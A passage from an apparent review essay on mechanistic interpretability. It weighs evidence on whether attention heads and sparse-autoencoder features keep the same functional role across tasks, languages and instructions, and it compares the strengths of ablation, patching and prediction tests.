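The word "suppression" alone is also too vague, because it can loosely describe heads with opposite effects on the answer. In the names task, L10H7 lowers the right name, while the negative mover head in GPT-2 Medium lowers the wrong one. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports that fully trained Pythia models also have heads that lower the wrong, repeated name.

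Copy suppression would explain the Pythia heads only if earlier components promote the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin found heads that copy this name early in training, when Pythia-160M chose the right name in only 32% of prompts. At that stage, the later suppression head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name. If similar copying heads are still active after training, silencing them should make the suppression head attend less to that name.

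Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about areas of the brain. *Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010) describes a group of theories in which evolution and development often put existing neural circuits to new uses, without the circuits necessarily losing their original functions. An area active in many tasks might perform the same useful operation in all of them, or its operation might vary. Researchers who name the area after the first task they study may mistake one use for the operation, but a description broad enough to cover every known use may not predict what the area will do in a new task.

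For attention heads, researchers can deal with this problem by fixing the description of a broad role first, then checking whether it predicts the size of a head's effects on tasks they didn't use to propose it, and comparing it with narrower alternatives. Campregher and colleagues come close to this, since copy suppression and falsehood suppression predict different results on their new prompts, but they tested only the direction of the change. A stricter test would predict how far the score of "Apple" falls, given how strongly the earlier layers predict it, and check whether the same calculation works for "Google" and "Mary".

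The 76.9% score is an average over ordinary web text, so it could hide a failure on a particular task. If sentences like those in the names task produced 2% of L10H7's total effect, the role could explain none of the head's effect on them and the overall score would drop by at most two points. Calculating the score separately for each task would reveal such a failure.

Averages can hide differences in direction too. Campregher and colleagues found that head L24H5 in Pythia-6.9B favors the false word in the prompt when the answer is a location, but the true answer when it is a language. Its average effect over all the prompts was close to zero. In GPT-2 Small, the main heads' effects varied between categories in strength but not in direction.

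The same approach could show whether L11.H4 in Pythia-410M has one job or two. If the head lowers whichever label the model already favors, removing it should help on rule prompts where the model is right and hurt on those where it is wrong. Wang reports only averages over both kinds of prompt. Copy suppression alone would not explain the antonym result, because the right answer usually doesn't appear earlier in the prompt for the head to attend to. If the head did raise the right antonym's score relative to other plausible words, researchers would need either a different broad role that predicts both effects or a second role for antonyms.

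## Features tested across languages and calculations

A suppression head's job is hard to pin down partly because a head can write in many directions. A feature has only one. If feature $j$ is active with strength $f_j$ and has direction $d_j$, removing it changes the activations at that layer by

$$-f_j\, d_j$$

in every context. Only the strength varies. The other two parts of its role can still differ between tasks: what activates the feature, and what later components do with its output.

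### Antonyms and synonyms in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary method that replaces the model's MLP blocks with 30 million features in this case, to find the features involved. They then traced how the active features affected one another and the answer.

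The three circuits shared groups of features that did not seem specific to any language. Of the 27 features in these groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in the simplified circuit for all three. A feature can therefore be active in two languages but matter much more in one of them.

To test the features' role, the researchers replaced one group at a time:

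| What they replaced | Where | Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operation, "antonym" | Middle layers, last token | "Synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" |
| The word, "small" | Early layers, at that word | Heat-related features from an English prompt about "hot" | An antonym of "hot" |
| The language | First few layers, last token | Features for a different language | The same answer in that language |

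The synonym swap worked in all three languages. The researchers took the synonym features from an English prompt, but the model still answered the French prompt with a French synonym and the Chinese prompt with a Chinese one. If the inserted features had only promoted particular English words, such as "little", the answers would have been in English.

The main reservation is that the intervention was strong. The researchers inserted the synonym features at six times their normal activation, and the answer changed only at about four times normal. As with the amplified outputs in Llama 3.1, the response was evoked by amplification. But the threshold was similar in each language, which suggests that later components respond to the features in much the same way.

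The later steps differ between languages. The shared features for saying "large" have stronger direct effects on the English words than on the French or Chinese ones, which depend more on language-specific features.

### Addition without a written sum

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model completes "36+59=". One of the features it uses responds to adding a number that ends in 6 and a number that ends in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. The researchers plotted such features on 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99.

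The same feature is active in text that contains no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period starts at minute 6 and the earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that this one will end at minute 45. In a list of references, the feature is active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

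The feature's activation alone is weak evidence that the model adds these numbers. The model could have memorized that volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the addition feature could be active without affecting the prediction. The researchers therefore replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9. The prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the original feature also changed the prediction, mainly through later features that represent the sum.

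This is good evidence that the feature does the same job in the citation as on plain sums, since its role on plain sums predicted the exact digit that would change. But it doesn't settle how to describe that job. Replacing a feature that meant "the answer ends in 5" with one that meant "the answer ends in 8" would give the same result. The plots can distinguish the two descriptions on plain sums. For citations, the researchers would need examples where the final 5 comes from 7 + 8, to see whether the feature stays inactive.

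*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, Llama does ordinary addition, 8 + 6 = 14, rather than moving around a circle of twelve months. Later layers then convert the result to February. Llama uses the same neurons for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours, and patching between plain sums and calendar questions had predictable results. The neurons therefore do the same calculation in both tasks, although the calendar questions require an extra step afterward.

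### The limits of a replacement model

Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuits in a replacement model, which only approximates Claude. It copies Claude's attention patterns for each prompt, so the method can't explain how those patterns form, and it adds error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. In the antonym circuit, the antonym features seem to promote "large" by changing where attention heads attend, which the method can't trace because the patterns are copied.

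The researchers say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The examples therefore show that a feature can keep its role in a new context, but not how often it does.

The swaps are stronger evidence than the traced circuits because the researchers carried them out in Claude itself. But some of the measured effects are not independent tests. The intervention holds activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the circuit's direct predictions. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's answer, which are not guaranteed to match the predictions.

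A replacement model can also predict the right answer while leaving out steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small hand-built network. The first layer checks whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and the second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced its activations perfectly without using any second-layer features, because its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly. The original network cannot compute the answer without its second-layer neuron.

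The same bias may affect transcoders for language models, but the evidence is indirect. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Transcoders that write only to their own layer didn't show this pattern. If the bias is common, a feature could appear to affect the answer directly in two tasks when it works through different intermediate steps in each.

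### Separating a function from its programming language

Researchers can also test a shared representation without first splitting it into features. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) asked whether models writing a program represent its computation separately from its programming language.

Each prompt starts with a description of the task, such as writing a Rust function that adds up the digits of a number, and ends with formatting instructions that are the same in every prompt. Once the model has processed the prompt, the researchers can block its attention to the description. The model then has to rely on information already stored at the shared ending.

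Christensen and colleagues screened 26 models, and the models best at coding could still write many correct programs this way. They selected three of these, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B, for the main experiments. They added RWKV-7, a recurrent network that carries all its information forward in a running state, and used Pythia-6.9B as a control because it had little training on code.

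In the transformers, the stored state $Z$ consists of the keys and values at the shared ending, which later tokens read through attention. If the model represents the function $f$ and the language $\lambda$ separately, then

$$Z(f, \lambda) \approx Z_0 + Z_F(f) + Z_L(\lambda)$$

where $Z_0$ is common to all the prompts. The difference between two functions should then be the same in every language. To turn a digit sum into a digit product in Rust, the researchers can calculate the difference from the other languages only:

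$$\Delta_F = \operatorname*{mean}_{\lambda' \neq \text{Rust}} \big[\bar Z(\text{product}, \lambda') - \bar Z(\text{sum}, \lambda')\big]$$

Here $\bar Z$ is the average state over prompts for the same function and language. A language edit, $\Delta_L$, is calculated in the same way from other functions.

The researchers also wrote prompts that leave out the function, the language or both. For these, an edit is the difference between prompts that specify the missing item and prompts that don't. This gives three tests, which all have the same correct result, a digit product in Rust:

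| Test | What the prompt specifies | What the researchers add |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Digit sum, Rust | The change from sum to product |
| Installation | Rust | The product function |
| Composition | Neither | The product function and Rust, from separate edits |

Composition is the most demanding of these tests. The prompt specifies neither the function nor the language, and neither edit was derived from a prompt for a digit product in Rust. If the model stored each combination of function and language separately, adding the two edits should not produce a working program.

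The researchers used four functions and nine target languages. They excluded Python as a target because the models write it by default, which would have inflated the scores. A trial succeeded only if the program passed six tests and was in the right language. In the three selected transformers and RWKV-7, edits taken from other languages generally had most of the effect of edits taken from the target language, and combining two edits also worked well. Adding a third edit, for whether the program uses a loop or recursion, was much harder. Pythia showed no comparable reuse.

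These results cover only simple functions that the models could already write with the description blocked. The edits also came from prompts with the same wording as the prompts they were applied to. When the wording differed, the edits still mostly worked, but less often.

### How abstract the stored functions are

Another experiment changed the function, language and wording together. The researchers calculated edits for modifications such as squaring or doubling the result, then applied them to functions they had not used in the calculation. The number of correct programs ranged from 48 out of 160 in Gemma-4-31B to 111 in RWKV-7, and none of the control edits produced the intended function. Of RWKV-7's 49 failures, 48 still contained a recognizable form of the modification. A pass-or-fail score can therefore miss an edit that has the right kind of effect but produces a faulty program.

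The representations of strategy and language aren't completely separate. An edit for iteration taken from a Haskell prompt carried some information about Haskell along with the strategy, and Gemma produced a Java program in a style closer to Haskell. Asking Gemma in words to use iteration gave a different Java program.

Averaging can hide such details. In another test, the model read one program for an invented function, *kanex*, which adds 1 to every digit before summing them. The researchers then moved the stored state into a prompt that asked for a program in a different language. In Gemma-4-31B, states from single prompts gave a correct program in 42 of 50 cases, but the average of those states gave an ordinary digit sum, without the added 1s, in all ten languages. An experiment based on averages can therefore confirm a broader role than the one the model represents on a particular prompt.

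All these edits change the stored state at many layers and positions at once. They show that later computation can use the same representation in different languages, but they don't identify the heads or features that produce it.

### When small transformers store a shared state

To study how such a state might arise, Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences. Each sequence combines one of three "functions" with one of eight "languages". The function sets the pattern of the symbols. In one function, every third symbol is usually the sum of the previous two, modulo 3. The language determines which tokens represent the symbols. Most symbols have tokens common to all the languages, and the rest have tokens specific to each language.

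The researchers knew exactly how the data were generated, so they could make ambiguous prompts. They chose symbols that would keep even an ideal observer close to a uniform guess among the three functions, and they used only tokens shared by the languages so that the language was ambiguous too. The prompts all ended with the same four blank tokens.

They compared transformers that could attend only to the current token and the previous seven with transformers that could attend to the whole sequence. Both kinds predicted the data almost perfectly, with a loss about 0.0008 nats above the theoretical minimum. On the composition test, however, the results were very different:

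| Model | Excess loss (nats) | Composition success |
|---|---|---|
| Attention limited to eight tokens | 0.00076 | 0.99 |
| Attention to the whole sequence | 0.00084 | 0.09 |

An ideal observer with no information about the function or the language would score about 0.03.

This is probably because the limited model has to pass information forward while it can still access the earlier tokens, whereas the other model can look back at the description at any time. So training on data with shared functions can produce a reusable state, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that the model will store one at the shared ending. The researchers note that this doesn't show that the same kind of data causes the representations in large language models.

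The researchers also caution against reading the 0.09 as evidence that the second model has no reusable representation. Even when its prompt specified the correct function and language, the model scored only 0.08 once they blocked attention to the description. The blank tokens held almost no usable information, so an edit there could do little. The model might still have a reusable representation at other positions.

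The same problem occurs in Mistral-Small-3.2, a full-size language model. Edits at the shared ending largely failed. They weren't strong enough to override the description when it was visible, and blocking the description made the model much worse at writing code. A failed patch is therefore evidence against a shared role only if the patched position normally carries the relevant information. One way to check this is to run the correct prompt with everything but that position blocked.

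### What activates a feature and what it causes

Researchers usually label a feature from the text that activates it most strongly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested how well such text predicts a feature's effect in two Gemma-2 models. They used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each feature's direction should promote. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much the model favors a token from the list after the researchers amplify the feature.

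A feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair. Few features scored highly on both measures.

A feature with a low output score may still be important. Arad and colleagues measured the score on one neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and counted only tokens from the feature's own list. A feature that helps the model find an antonym might have no clear effect there, because the prompt contains no word to reverse.

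The same feature can also have different effects in different calculations. When Claude completes "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", as they would in a simple sum. In the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced, these features also activate later features that use the 9 to reach 27. The same input activates the 4 + 5 features in both calculations, but in the longer one their output is an intermediate result. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine whether Claude answers 9 or 27.

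In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in Gemma-2-2B. They removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. One group of features came from four tasks in which the model had to use information in the prompt, such as copying a word that followed an earlier random sequence. They selected features active in at least 90% of the examples.

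In a task where certain words in the prompt stand for a label, removing nine of these features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. But only three of the 239 features selected across all the tasks and three types of autoencoder changed the logits in one consistent direction. The total counts a feature once for each task in which it was selected.

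The other 236 may still do the same job each time. A feature that helps with copying should promote "apple" when the word to copy is "apple", and "car" when it is "car". The synonym swap in Claude also promoted a different word in each language, even though one description predicted all three results. A test that required the same change in the logits every time would wrongly conclude that such a feature had changed jobs.

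Hoang and colleagues tested features selected for their link to a city's country. Only 25 of the 10,632 features with enough data had a consistent effect, although consistency seems more likely for features that represent a particular fact. Another 14% to 36%, depending on the autoencoder, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over a few directions. For example, removing a feature for France might make other countries more likely in one sentence and affect words for languages in another.

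Researchers can't tell from the shape of these effects whether a feature does one operation on different words or does different operations. To find out, they would have to predict the result for each prompt. If removing a feature makes the model less likely to output the copied word in some tasks but has an unrelated effect in others, the feature responds to the same property in all of them but doesn't have the same role. A head's effect can similarly change with the instruction.

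## The same heads under a changed instruction

When two tasks use different text, a head may behave differently only because its input differs. Mohapatra and Bassett kept the facts in the prompt the same and changed only the question about them. They measured whether the same heads still responded to the same facts and affected later components in the same way.

### One set of facts, two questions

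Each prompt describes three possible one-way links among three points with made-up names. With letters in place of the names, one prompt states:

- The link from A to B is present.
- The link from B to C is present.
- The link from A to C is absent.

The two prompts are identical except for the question. The path question asks whether the first two links are both present, which would connect A to C through B, and the answer is true. The direct-link question asks whether the link from A to C is present, and the answer is false.

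The researchers studied Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Falcon-H1. In each model they followed three attention heads, called H1, H2 and H3 in order of depth, and one later point in the residual stream, all at the last token. In four of the models, they chose the heads partly because removing information from them made the right answer less likely, so those heads are not a random sample.

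### Influence and importance

Influence measures how far a change at one site moves a later site. For each site, Mohapatra and Bassett found a task direction, which is the difference between its average activations under the two questions, without the part that separates true answers from false ones. They pushed a head's output forward along its task direction by two standard deviations, let the rest of the model run, and then repeated this with a backward push. The influence of site $i$ on site $j$ is

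$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}, \qquad \delta = 2$$

Here $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are the later site's positions along its own task direction after the two pushes, also measured in standard deviations. Everything between the two sites responds normally, so influence includes effects that travel through indirect routes, which path patching would exclude.

Importance is the result of an ordinary ablation. If $m$ is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and $m_i^{\text{replace}}$ is the same difference after site $i$'s activation has its average value, then

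$$P_i = m - m_i^{\text{replace}}$$

In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the influence of H1 on H2 was −0.0145 with the path question and 0.00101 with the direct-link question. The two pushes to H1 are four standard deviations apart, so H2 moved slightly backward with the path question, by 0.058 standard deviations, and hardly at all with the direct-link question, by 0.004. H1's influence on H3 more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, while its influence on the residual site fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346.

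The other models also changed, but not in the same way. Moving from the path question to the direct-link question increased H2's influence on H3 in Gemma and Llama. In Qwen and the larger Falcon model, it reduced H2's influence on the residual site.

To compare the two measures, the researchers treated a model's six influence values under each question as a vector and calculated the angle between the two vectors. They did the same with the four importance values. An angle of zero means the relative pattern is the same, even if every value is larger under one question. In all four models they compared, the angle was larger for influence than for importance, by between 0.8 and 30 degrees.

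The importance vectors barely rotate whatever the heads do, because the residual site accounts for at least 97.8% of their squared length. This site combines the output of all earlier components, so it naturally matters far more than any one head. In Gemma, its importance fell from 8.04 logits to 3.31, yet the importance pattern rotated by only 4 degrees. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that heads change how they affect one another while their contributions to the answer stay much the same.

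With only the three heads included, the difference between the measures is no longer consistent:

| Model | Rotation of influence | Rotation of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 8.5° | 12.7° |

Influence rotated more in two models and less in the other two, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero in all four. In Gemma, neither pattern changed much. Experiments that change the question inside the model give better evidence that a head's role can depend on the question.

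### Switching the question inside the model

For these experiments, the prompts number the three facts and ask whether the link in Fact 1 or Fact 2 is present. Gemma and Qwen answer such questions correctly without further training. Mohapatra and Bassett recorded the residual stream before layer 12 under each question and calculated the average difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{task}} = \bar h(\text{asks about Fact 2}) - \bar h(\text{asks about Fact 1})$$

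They used only prompts in which the first two links were both present or both absent. Both questions then had the same answer, so the difference should represent which fact the question is about and not whether the answer is true.

Next, they added $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ to the residual stream while each model processed a question about Fact 1, from the fact number in the question to the last token. The question was still about Fact 1, but both models answered as if it were about Fact 2. Subtracting $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ from the residual stream during a question about Fact 2 had the reverse effect.

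The edit switched the answer in all 512 prompts for which the two questions had different answers. In another 512 prompts, the two questions had the same answer, and the models still gave it every time. An edit that merely turned "true" into "false" would have failed on this second group. Random edits of the same size left all 1,024 answers unchanged.

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, had already made models answer one prompt's question from another prompt's text. For example, one prompt tells a story and asks which city it is set in, while another tells a different story and asks for the main character's name. They copied the residual stream at the first prompt's last token, in a middle layer, into the second prompt. The model then named the city in the second story. In 98 of 106 cases, across 18 models and a range of tasks, the answer to the first question, taken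 from the second text, got at least 70% of the probability that a correct answer normally gets. The method also worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the inserted vector represents more than the wording or layout.

### The same heads respond to the other fact

Mohapatra and Bassett measured what individual heads do after the switch. For each fact $f$, they compared a head's output on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether that link is present. $E_f$ is the average squared distance between the two outputs, and the head's response share for the fact is

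$$\frac{E_f}{E_1 + E_2 + E_3}$$

The table gives the average squared distances before and after the edit when the text asks about Fact 1, along with the change in Fact 2's share:

| Model and head | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 | Change in Fact 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 | +79 points |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 | 0.1 → 0.1 | +97 points |
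| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 | 2.7 → 2.3 | +69 points |
| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 | 1.1 → 1.9 | +92 points |

After the edit, each head responds to Fact 2 instead of Fact 1, and about as strongly as before.

The edit also changed how the heads affected one another. The researchers measured this influence again, along the directions that separate a present link from an absent one, and compared it with the pattern under a written question about the other fact. The edit reduced the squared distance between the two patterns by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen, which means the ordinary distance fell by about three quarters and one half, respectively. The edited models therefore came to resemble models that had read the other question, both in what the heads responded to and in how they affected one another.

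Heads outside the selected set also switched. Mohapatra and Bassett gave all 672 heads in Gemma and all 1,600 in Qwen a score between −1 and 1, where a positive score means that the head's response shifted toward the other fact. In the last nine layers, the median score was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. A change this widespread suggests that the later heads mostly respond to a selection the model has already made.

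### How much single heads contribute to the switch

To test how much H2 and H3 contribute to the new answer, the researchers left the edit in place but restored the original output of one head at a time. In Gemma, the edit had moved the logit difference by 18.0 in favor of the other question's answer. Restoring H2 moved the difference back by 0.20 (1.1%), and restoring H3 moved it back by 0.29 (1.6%). In Qwen, the figures were 0.6% and 1.4%.

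The heads may be responding to the other fact without doing much to produce the answer. Alternatively, dozens of heads may pass on the same information, so restoring any one of them leaves the rest to support the new answer, even if the heads together are essential. Restoring large groups of heads would distinguish these explanations.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the model's representation of a single link from absent to present or the reverse. In Gemma, changing the A-to-B link affected the answer by 13.1 logits more when the question depended on that link than when it didn't. Restoring the residual stream at a later layer, at the tokens between the question and the answer, reduced this gap to 6.4 logits, while random changes of the same size left it at about 13.3. About half of the gap therefore depends on what the model has written at those tokens by that layer, but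 the experiment doesn't identify which of the many possible heads and MLP blocks wrote it.

### Predicting one head's response from another's

If the question changes how H3 uses H2's output, a description of their connection under one question should work less well under the other. To test this, Mohapatra and Bassett pushed H2's output along two directions and recorded the resulting changes in H3. If $a_k$ is the change at H2 and $b_k$ is the change at H3, they combined the measurements into a matrix:

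$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{b_k\, a_k^{\top}}{\lVert a_k \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying any new change in H2's output by $M$ gives a predicted change in H3's. The researchers built one matrix for each prompt without the edit and another with it. They then replaced H2's output with its output on a prompt in which one fact was different, and tried to predict H3's response:

| Prediction | Mean squared error, Gemma | Mean squared error, Qwen |
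|---|---|---|
| H3 does not change | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Average of the two matrices | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Matrix for the current condition | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |

Using the matrix for the current condition instead of the average reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. In Gemma, the connection between the heads clearly depends on which question the model is answering. The result in Qwen is much weaker. Even the matrix for the current condition had an error only 19% lower than predicting no change, so it captured little of how H2 affects H3 under either question.

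The improvement was also concentrated in Facts 1 and 2, with almost none for Fact 3. Each matrix came from measurements on the same prompt where it was used to predict H3's response. The test therefore shows that the connection differs between conditions, but it doesn't show that researchers could measure the connection once and predict H3's response on a new prompt.

In another test, the researchers asked versions of Gemma and Qwen that they had fine-tuned on these problems whether two links were both present. They kept this question the same and made the same change to H2's output in two contexts that differed only in the second link. The first link decided the answer when the second was present, but the answer was false regardless of the first link when the second was absent.

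When the first link decided the answer, H3's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. The same change in one head's output can therefore have different effects on a later head. In Gemma, however, after a correction for the effect of random changes, the result held for one of the two links and slightly reversed for the other.

### The case for one fixed function

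The edit and the changed questions do not change the model's weights. One can therefore say that each head always applies the same function, and its outputs differ because its inputs differ. On this view, the edit changes what earlier layers write into the residual stream, and H3 processes the new vectors exactly as it would in any other prompt.

The different matrices for Gemma don't refute this, because a fixed function can respond differently to the same change depending on the starting input. For example, if $f(x) = x^2$, a small increase in $x$ raises $f(x)$ by about two times that increase near $x = 1$ and about six times near $x = 3$. A head's attention weights also depend nonlinearly on its input, so a fixed head can respond strongly to a change in one context and weakly to the same change in another.

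This reading is of practical use largely because researchers can learn a good deal about a head without running the model. Elhelo and Geva (2024) showed this in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They used a head's weights to estimate how strongly it promotes one token when it reads another, as earlier researchers had done for successor heads and copy suppression. To test for a "country to capital" operation, they counted how often the right capital was among the tokens that the head promoted most for each country.

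They then compared these scores with the heads' outputs when Llama-3.1 8B processed text. The correlation was 0.85 for capitals and 0.95 for copying names. In one model, removing the heads with the highest scores for capitals reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads reduced it only to 95%. Merullo and colleagues also recovered almost the whole IOI circuit, including the connections from inhibition heads to mover heads, from GPT-2 Small's weights without running the model.

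A head's weights don't fully predict what it does in context. For giving a word's last letter, the correlation between the prediction from the weights and the heads' behavior was 0.67 when Elhelo and Geva forced the heads to attend only to the word itself, but 0.36 when the heads attended normally. They acknowledge that a head may switch operations depending on the context. Their method also leaves out the matrices that determine where a head attends, and the main effect of a changed instruction could easily be on attention.

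### The case for a changed role

Alternatively, a head's role can include its inputs and the later use of its output. In philosophy of science, Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, makes a related distinction between isolated and contextual descriptions of a part. "The heart contracts" is isolated because it mentions nothing outside the heart. "The heart circulates blood" is contextual because the heart can do this only when the blood vessels are connected in the right way. Craver argues that a complete description of a part's role includes both.

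In the test with two links, H2's output changed in the same way in both cases, but the effects on H3 differed. A description of H2 alone could not have predicted this difference. A researcher would also need to know what else H3 was receiving.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found in *Causal Head Gating* that a head's contribution can vary even when the task and the model stay the same. They multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, then adjusted these numbers to make the right text as likely as possible. They did this ten times for each of three tasks in four Llama models. On syntax questions, about 70% of the heads helped in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% helped in all ten. They conclude that a head may help or interfere depending on which other heads are active.

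This is strong evidence that a head's contribution depends on the rest of the network, but weaker evidence that the head does a different job. Suppose two heads copy the answer and the model needs only one of them. One run of the search might keep the first head, and another run might keep the second. Each head would seem helpful in some runs and irrelevant in others, although both were copying throughout. Nam and colleagues note that their method doesn't reveal what a head computes.

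A contextual role can also carry over to a new task. Wang's labels "writer" and "canceller" are contextual, but in all three Pythia models, the group of heads that helped with one kind of number rule also helped with the other kind, and the group that hurt with one also hurt with the other.

The contextual view also has a problem, because it lets almost anything have a role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* discusses dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt affects how the pipe works, but it seems odd to call this its function. The philosopher Robert Cummins, who developed the theory, replied that a part has a function only relative to the ability that researchers want to explain. An attention head's role therefore has to be defined relative to a task, and a tiny effect on the answer may not be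 worth calling a role.

### What this means for claims of reuse

Either view makes the question of reuse trivial if taken to an extreme. If a head has the same role whenever it computes the same function, every head does the same job in every task, because its weights never change. If any difference in input or later effect counts as a new role, almost no head does the same job twice. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with brain areas that are active in many tasks.

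Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network has no single correct division into parts, and that researchers should judge descriptions by how well they support prediction and intervention.

By this standard, the best description of H3 in Gemma is "H3 responds to whichever fact the question asks about." As with the suppression head L10H7, this description lies between the narrowest ("H3 responds to Fact 1") and the broadest ("H3 applies its weights to its input"). It fits the results before and after the edit, including the nearly equal sizes of the two responses. Under this description, the head responds to the same thing in both cases.

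The description can also be tested. If it is right, H3 should respond to the links from A to B and from B to C with the path question, but only to the link from A to C with the direct-link question. A head that followed the number in the question without using the meaning of the fact would not do this.

It is less clear what H3 writes. The response shares measure how much its output changes, but not in which direction. H3 might write "the link in question is present" in both cases, or it might write something different for each fact. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by comparing the directions of the two changes, as Pandey did for sycophancy and false statements. A stricter test would take H3's output from a question about Fact 1 and insert it while the model answers a question about Fact 2. Since H3 alone has so little effect on the answer, researchers would probably have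 to move the outputs of many heads together.

A head's effect on later components is the part of its role that changes most clearly, and it matters most to anyone who wants to alter a model's behavior. Mohapatra and Bassett suggest that measurements of influence could help researchers change one behavior while leaving others alone. Their results also imply that researchers can't safely assume an intervention will have the same effect under one instruction as it did under another. In the small Falcon model, even the direction in which H1 moved H2 depended on the question.

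## What each test can and cannot show

A test supports the claim that a component does the same job in two tasks only if different jobs would probably have given a different result. Researchers have used seven kinds of test for functional reuse, and they differ widely by this standard:

| Test | Rival explanation it excludes | Rival explanation it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared membership in two circuits | The tasks use entirely separate components | The component does different jobs, or the model needs it for almost everything |
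| Ablation across tasks | The component is irrelevant to one of the tasks | The model needs it in both tasks for different reasons |
| Inspection of attention and output | The component reads from or promotes unrelated kinds of word | The model doesn't use the output, or uses it differently |
| Comparison of write directions or subspaces | The component is active in both tasks but writes unrelated things | The answer depends on the output in only one task |
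| Path-by-path comparison | The output affects different later components | The same connections carry different information |
| Cross-task patching | Later components can't use one task's output in the other | The tasks share only an answer format, or the patch activates an unusual pathway |
| Prediction of downstream changes | The answer changes by a route that the role doesn't include | A broader or narrower role makes the same predictions |

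### Membership and ablation

The results of Li and Subramani are the clearest evidence that membership and ablation are weak tests. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, IOI and multiple-choice science questions. For each task in each model, they collected the attention heads and MLP blocks that appeared in the circuits of at least half of 1,000 examples. They set the outputs of these components to zero and measured how far accuracy fell on every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop on task $A$ from ablating task $B$'s circuit, then

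$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

This gap averaged only 0.7 percentage points with one of the two search methods. For most tasks, ablating the circuit still reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and blocks, so the circuits weren't arbitrary. A component can therefore belong to both circuits, and be part of a set that matters in both tasks, without doing anything specific to either task.

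Which components a circuit includes also depends on the search method. Circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56 when this method found both, while two circuits for the same task had an average IoU of only 0.23 when different methods found them.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and the other three were attention heads. One head gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. The other two attended to words that mattered for each task.

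Ablation can show that two tasks need different components. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that addition did not share with another task, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average. When the components were single neurons, the average gap rose to 29.4 points with one search method and 26.8 with the other. But a small gap doesn't show that shared components do the same job, and ablation can miss a component's role if other components compensate for its removal.

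Ablation is more informative when the tasks compared vary in how similar they are. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied how an irrelevant fact can distract a model. For example, putting "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" before "The capital of China is" makes Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "Tokyo". For each of 19 relations, such as country and capital, they searched for 80 heads whose ablation reduces this effect, then ablated the same heads on the other relations.

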